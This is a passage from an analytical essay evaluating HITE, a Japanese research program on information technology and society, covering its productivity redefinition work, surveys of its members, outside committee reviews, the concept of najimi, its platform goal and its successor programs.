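Moonshot is a Japanese government program with ambitious technical goals. Its Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, mainly through avatars, which include robots and on-screen figures that people operate remotely. The government expected avatars to raise productivity as the workforce shrinks. Many of the engineers cared more about including people shut out of ordinary jobs.

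HITE's team, drawn entirely from its management team, started by mapping the problems of an aging society and then got stuck. They made progress again after Norihiro Hagita, the Goal 1 program director, said he wanted to consider what wealth is. The two sides decided to redefine productivity. They expected this to take about a year, but it took two, from August 2021 to August 2023.

Labor productivity is output divided by labor input. A manager who wants to raise it should hire only the most efficient people, so it counts against a disabled or elderly person who works more slowly. The group first tried to add well-being to the measure, but could not agree on how to put a number on it. HITE then proposed to leave well-being out and change the denominator to the total population. This "inclusive productivity" splits into two parts:

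output ÷ population = (output ÷ workers) × (workers ÷ population)

Avatars could raise output by making each worker more effective or by letting more people work. For example, in a society of 100 people where 50 workers make ten units each, total output is 500 units. If avatars allowed ten more people to work, and each of those ten made four units, the total would rise to 540.

| | Before | After |
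|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 60 |
| Total output | 500 | 540 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 9 |
| Share of people working | 50% | 60% |
| Output per person | 5 | 5.4 |

The newcomers make the society less productive by the old measure, output per worker, because they produce less than the existing average of ten units. They still make it more productive by the new measure, output per person, which rises with anything they add.

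Economists have long used output per person and split it in this way, so the new idea was to make it a target for an engineering program. This measure removes the reason to exclude slower workers, but it includes only output recorded in economic statistics. If the ten newcomers had previously spent their days caring for grandchildren, the figure would still rise to 5.4, because nobody had counted the care they gave up. HITE was then funding a British-Japanese project on unpaid domestic work, whose researchers could have raised this objection.

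At the last workshop, members of three avatar projects used the formula and a diagram of economic and other goals to describe their own work. Kokuryo says they often argued fiercely, and that the common tools helped them understand each other. He calls it a first step for Goal 1 in talking to the Cabinet Office and society. He does not say that Moonshot adopted the measure.

### From a project to a ministry

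Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, is the clearest link between HITE's research and government. He worked on Asada's project and from January 2020 led a British-Japanese project on how to distribute legal liability when people and AI systems act together. He also sat on an economy ministry panel on new models of governance, and in August 2020 he gave it a presentation on redesigning liability law to make "co-regulation" effective. Under co-regulation, the state sets goals and companies work out how to meet them, so the law has to give companies a reason to do this honestly. In August 2022 the ministry published a report on "agile governance", in which regulators and companies keep revising rules as a technology changes. Inatani also joined a Digital Agency panel on legal reform.

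Kokuryo describes this as a case in which proposals were "adopted" and developed further. The results he lists are two panels, a set of slides and the ministry's report, which are all advisory and not laws or regulations. The ministry's report does show that officials were interested in the approach Inatani was working on, but nobody has separated his influence from that of the other panel members.

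Kokuryo lists other grantees who advised the government, but the dates weaken the case that HITE led to their appointments. Ema and three other HITE researchers joined the internal affairs ministry's conference on networked AI in October 2016, a month before the first HITE projects began, so HITE had evidently chosen some people whom officials already consulted. Ema joined the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council in May 2023. The HITE project may have helped her get that appointment, but her nearly seven years on the earlier conference may have helped too.

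## What the surveys and evaluations found

RISTEX commissioned a survey of HITE's advisers and researchers in 2018, and HITE's managers surveyed the projects again in 2023. A committee of outside members reviewed the program in 2019 and 2024. Its members had no stake in HITE, but they worked mainly from Kokuryo's written reports and presentation and a question session, so most of their facts came from the program.

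### What members thought in 2018

Keiichiro Tahara and Kohei Kikuchi of the Institute for Future Engineering, a research foundation, ran the first survey online over two weeks in May and June 2018. All 11 advisers replied, and so did 49 of 57 project members. HITE's managers had picked the 57, who included the leaders of the 11 projects then running. Most of the others had attended the retreats or joined the mailing list. The sample probably missed the researchers least involved in HITE, who might have thought less of it.

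Of the 49 members, 38 said HITE's activities had influenced how they carried out their projects, although only 11 of them chose the stronger of the two positive answers. When asked to name up to three activities that had influenced them most, 21 members picked the retreats and 12 picked conversations with their assigned adviser. All 11 advisers expected HITE to reach its goals at least reasonably well, but three thought it had made little progress in building the network needed to spread its results.

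Members gave their weakest answers about the intended users of the research. Only nine members thought they were doing enough to reach these users. Another 29 were doing something but not enough, ten planned to start, and one had no plans. Tahara and Kikuchi found that members described the users rather vaguely. One listed every stakeholder: citizens, government, industry and policymakers.

Thirty members commented on the co-evolution platform. One complained that HITE's managers did not know who would use each project's results and merely encouraged the projects to cooperate, so the program was hardly different from an ordinary research grant. Another could not understand why RISTEX did not give credit for academic research. Others wanted a clear picture of the platform, while one preferred to be left alone to pursue the project's own aims. The favorable figures are easier to believe because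 members were evidently willing to criticize their funder. However, the survey came early, when the projects from the second call had been running for only about eight months.

### What projects said they owed to HITE

HITE's managers sent the second questionnaire to all 24 projects in October and November 2023, when most of the grants had ended. Sixteen replied, and Kokuryo gives the number of them that agreed with each statement. The last column below shows how much the share among all 24 could vary, depending on how the other eight would have answered.

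| Statement | Projects agreeing, of 16 | Possible share of all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The research would not have happened without HITE | 11 | 46–79% |
| HITE sped up the research | 8 | 33–67% |
| The content would have been different elsewhere | 8 | 33–67% |
| HITE strengthened the project's base of knowledge and people | 12 | 50–83% |
| HITE widened our network of researchers | 13 | 54–88% |
| HITE widened our network beyond researchers | 11 | 46–79% |

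The figures on networks are the most useful, because researchers know whom they have met. The first figure is much harder to interpret, because grantees had to guess what they would have done without the money, and they had good reason to flatter the funder if they wanted their field to keep receiving grants. Projects could tick several answers, and at least three must have said both that HITE sped up their research and that the research would not have existed without it. Both could be true of a project with several strands, but the overlap suggests that some projects read the first statement loosely.

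HITE also had no comparison group, although the teams behind the 166 applications for full projects that reviewers turned down could have served as one. RISTEX would have learned far more about what its money changed by asking those teams whether they did the research anyway than by asking the winners. The claim that the funding made the research possible would be weaker if a team that narrowly missed a grant in 2018 had published the same study with a university's money, and stronger if the team had dropped the idea.

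### The argument over *najimi*

In March 2019 the evaluation committee approved of a society with *najimi* as an ideal but found it abstract. The committee accepted HITE's reasons for leaving the word undefined in its calls but wanted a definition by the end of the program. It also wanted an account of how information technology differs from other technologies, an English expression for *najimi* and, if possible, some indicator of how well a society accepts a technology.

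HITE kept the projects' definitions of *najimi* confidential so that people would speak freely. According to Kokuryo, about a third of the projects that had finished reporting described *najimi* as a moving balance that somebody has to keep adjusting. The advisers reached much the same view, and one said that things may rattle for a while as long as the whole keeps running.

In December 2023 HITE adopted a two-part definition. First, technology development and the improvement of society and well-being move forward together as a matter of course. Second, when a technology conflicts with the kind of society people want to build, they can resolve the conflict, or at least have what they need to do so.

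The second part makes the idea more realistic because it does not require constant agreement. Suppose a nursing home installs cameras that detect falls, and some residents object to being watched. The home could still have *najimi* if the residents, staff and manufacturer had a workable way to settle the matter, for instance by replacing the video with a floor sensor in the bedrooms. But HITE did not specify who decides what kind of society people want, a question similar to one the audience raised at the 2016 forum. The standard is also easy to meet, because almost any country with courts and a parliament could claim to have the means to resolve a conflict.

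At the meeting where HITE's managers discussed the definition, somebody suggested that *najimi* might be close to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo agreed that the two are closely related but saw alignment as a technical problem for designers, and left the comparison for later work. The main difference is that alignment research mostly adjusts the machine to people's goals, whereas *najimi* also involves changes in people, laws and habits. Software that schedules shifts exactly as a manager intends is aligned with the manager, but if it leaves the staff unable to plan their family lives, it has no *najimi* with the workplace. Some alignment researchers also ask whose intentions should count, so the two ideas overlap more than this example suggests.

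In April 2024 the committee, now with a new chair and half of its earlier members, called HITE's work on the definition of *najimi* reasonable. It liked HITE's picture of society and technology changing together, and thought that leaving the word's meaning open might have attracted a wider range of proposals. It did not raise its request for an indicator again, although HITE had not supplied one. HITE had also not settled on an English translation. The committee seems to have accepted that HITE had thought hard about a difficult concept, without requiring it to show that anyone can use the definition to tell a society with *najimi* from one without it.

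### Whether HITE built its platform

The platform mattered more, because it was what HITE had promised to produce. In 2019 the committee could not tell what form it would finally take. It was unclear whether the platform would be a panel of citizens or of interested parties, at what stage of a technology's development it would work, and who would use it after HITE closed. One suggestion was a hub where visitors could see the current state of research on the ethics of information technology. The committee also noted from the 2018 survey that project teams did not fully understand HITE's goals.

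Kokuryo answered in 2023 that HITE itself was the platform. He described three components (concepts, a community and tools) and six functions that such a platform needs:

1. Anticipating issues and imagining futures. Yuichi Washida's project, for example, taught companies to build scenarios from early signs of change.
2. Creating a common understanding, as the projects on responsibility tried to do.
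3. Discussing the chosen issues, at the retreats and elsewhere.
4. Communicating with the public, through exhibitions and online seminars.
5. Looking for practical answers with outside partners, as in the ERATO and Moonshot collaborations.
6. Building networks of people, which all the other activities served.

Some projects had planned to build software for the platform but gave up. Kokuryo still concluded that HITE had broadly met its goal, which he described as either building a platform for continuing discussion or recommending that one was necessary. This goal was easier to meet than the one in the ministry's 2016 notice, which did not include the second option.

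But if HITE was the platform, it closed in March 2024. Kokuryo knew this and considered ways to keep the platform going. An independent association would need a strong and steady sponsor, which he thought unrealistic. Universities could offer courses, but each would have to decide for itself. JST would find it hard to run a permanent institute. Partners had shared some of the costs of joint activities, but the platform could not support itself financially.

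The committee valued the list of functions but disagreed that HITE had established a platform. It considered the result a prototype whose parts the projects had shown to be feasible, and it saw no clear prospect that the prototype would continue. It added that the goal had been too vague to discuss whether HITE had built the platform and, if not, why not.

The committee was right about the vagueness, but it could have been firmer about whether the platform would last. HITE wanted a platform that could keep the discussion going, but by Kokuryo's own account it had not secured money and staff for one after the program ended. HITE fell short on that part of the goal, and the committee could have judged this without an exact definition of a platform. It is harder to judge whether the prototype was good, because HITE drew up the list of six functions at the end from things it had already done,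 so the list would naturally fit the program.

### What the committee praised

The committee praised the collaborations most. It said the way the 2018 workshop with British researchers led to a joint call for proposals was ideal, and urged RISTEX to use the experience elsewhere. It considered it significant that the ERATO and Moonshot programs had approached HITE for help, and credited HITE with bringing together lawyers and philosophers to study harm caused by AI. It also praised the magazine. The committee thought HITE could be a model for RISTEX's later work. It also thought RISTEX should consider budgeting for such activities by a management team, since HITE's advisers had taken on a great deal.

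The praise for what HITE organized is well founded, because the meetings, the joint call and the publications are all on record. The committee also supposed that HITE had helped society take a broader and more flexible view of information technology, but it cited no evidence, and neither survey had asked anybody outside the program. The committee complained that Kokuryo's report did not make clear how HITE judged the results of its projects as a whole, or where HITE thought they fell short.

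### Too late for generative AI

HITE made its last call for projects in 2019, before generative AI spread to the general public in 2022, so it never sought projects aimed directly at the technology. The committee was proud that RISTEX had started the program before this happened, but wished HITE had considered how generative AI changed its picture of a society with *najimi*. It would have welcomed even some further comment from the program or its projects. It conceded that most projects had ended by then and that money was short, and said nobody could have foreseen the rapid spread before 2022.

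That last concession is generous to a program whose first task was to foresee changes. By Kokuryo's own account, language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT series appeared between 2018 and 2020, when HITE was still choosing or starting projects. In the 2018 survey, some advisers were already concerned that HITE's research might not be keeping up with the technology. Predicting ChatGPT's popularity would have been difficult, but HITE could have reserved some money for unexpected developments. The committee drew a similar lesson and asked RISTEX to find ways to reorganize or extend projects as a technology changes.

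Individual grantees did respond to generative AI. Hirotaka Osawa, who had led a project on science fiction, was president of Japan's science fiction writers' club when it published recommendations on generative AI for users, companies, lawmakers and researchers. Kokuryo discussed generative AI in his final report as work still to be done. Asked in the same report about unexpected outcomes, he wrote that there were none in particular, which is odd because emergence was one of the program's key terms.

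### How three projects scored

HITE also evaluated each project when it ended. Kokuryo, Shiroyama and the nine advisers did this instead of the outside committee, joined by one or two evaluation specialists. Most of the raters were therefore grading projects they had selected and guided, but the group still gave quite different marks to three projects from the 2018 call.

| Project leader and subject | Direct cost (million yen) | Overall result | Contribution to HITE's goals |
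|---|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Suzuki: philosophy of AI | 15.9 | Limited | Some |
| Hirotaka Osawa: AI in science fiction | 28.4 | A certain level | Great |
| Masahiko Shoji: dialogue and media | 46.5 | Sufficient | Great |

Suzuki, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, wanted to update the philosophy of AI. His team traced earlier doubts about AI to the problems of how a machine can grasp what a word means and how it can tell which of countless facts are relevant to a task. The team found that deep learning might partly overcome both. But it failed to hire a postdoctoral researcher, spent much of its time learning about AI, and did not produce the concept maps it had promised. Kokuryo and the other raters saw no new philosophical problems in the results. In August 2022 they accepted the team's conclusion that there was no prospect yet of an AI as versatile as a living mind, and that research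 should favor AI built for particular tasks. General-purpose language models have since made that advice outdated.

Osawa's team at the University of Tsukuba analyzed 115 fictional AIs and sorted them statistically into four types: human-like, machine-like, companions, and systems that run in the background like infrastructure. The team thought the last two could be better guides to real societies, because the first two relied on stereotypes. In a test with new recruits at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, the team also compared ordinary scenario planning with "science fiction prototyping", in which people invent a future through characters and imaginary gadgets. People found the ideas from science fiction prototyping newer and more provocative but less realistic, and about as acceptable as business proposals. The project's evaluators praised the team's energy but criticized it for not making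 its findings easily visible to the public. They admitted that HITE's managers should have done more to share the results with other projects.

Shoji's team made HITE's magazine and used manga to raise questions about technology. Its 2021 exhibition on death and technology led the railway company Tokyu to host a second one, which drew nearly 10,000 visitors in 2022. Kokuryo and the other raters gave this project the highest mark of the three, but they were unsure whether it had achieved its stated purpose of helping to create a lasting platform for dialogue. They also thought the exhibition dealt more with death than with particular technologies. They may have given the high mark mainly because the project succeeded in reaching the public.

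The raters gave a range of marks, so they did not approve everything automatically, and their criticisms are specific enough to be useful. But they were close to the work. Kaoru Sunada belonged to the same research center as Shoji, and Fumihiro Murakami worked for the Mitsubishi Research Institute, Osawa's partner. RISTEX lists the raters for each year's projects together and does not say whether anyone abstained from rating any project.

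### After HITE

Kokuryo ended his report by asking RISTEX to keep funding programs that look for problems while a technology is developing, and to extend them to fields such as gene editing. His best argument was that Japanese officials change posts often, so in international talks on AI Japan needs researchers who can stay with the subject and keep its proposals up to date. He had heard that many of these researchers worked unpaid. The committee supported him, noting that Japan had very few specialists in the area, and suggested that RISTEX could maintain a platform itself as a permanent hub, as well as funding separate projects.

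By then RISTEX already had another program, RInCA, which it had started in 2020. RInCA covers the ethical, legal and social issues of science and technology in general and also aims to train specialists. It could have been influenced by the committee's 2019 review, which had urged RISTEX to take Kokuryo's earlier request for continued funding seriously, but not by the final review, which came four years after RInCA began. Some people from HITE also went on to work in RInCA. Ryuma Shineha, who had worked with HITE's molecular robotics researchers, led a RInCA project on assessing new technologies from 2020 to 2024. HITE also planned its last retreat as a joint meeting with RInCA and a RISTEX study group on genome ethics, to pass on its contacts.

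JST's brochure of October 2025 marks HITE as finished and lists RInCA without that label. RISTEX still works with other JST departments to study ethical issues alongside technical research, and it lists the combination of brains and AI as one subject. This resembles what HITE did with ERATO, but HITE was not the only source of the practice, since the genome group had begun similar work in the 2018 fiscal year. The brochure does not list a permanent hub of the kind the committee had in mind among RISTEX's main activities. RISTEX does return to projects some time after they end to trace how people have developed and used the results. Such a study of HITE could check whether the contacts that 13 projects reported in 2023 outlasted the projects' grants.
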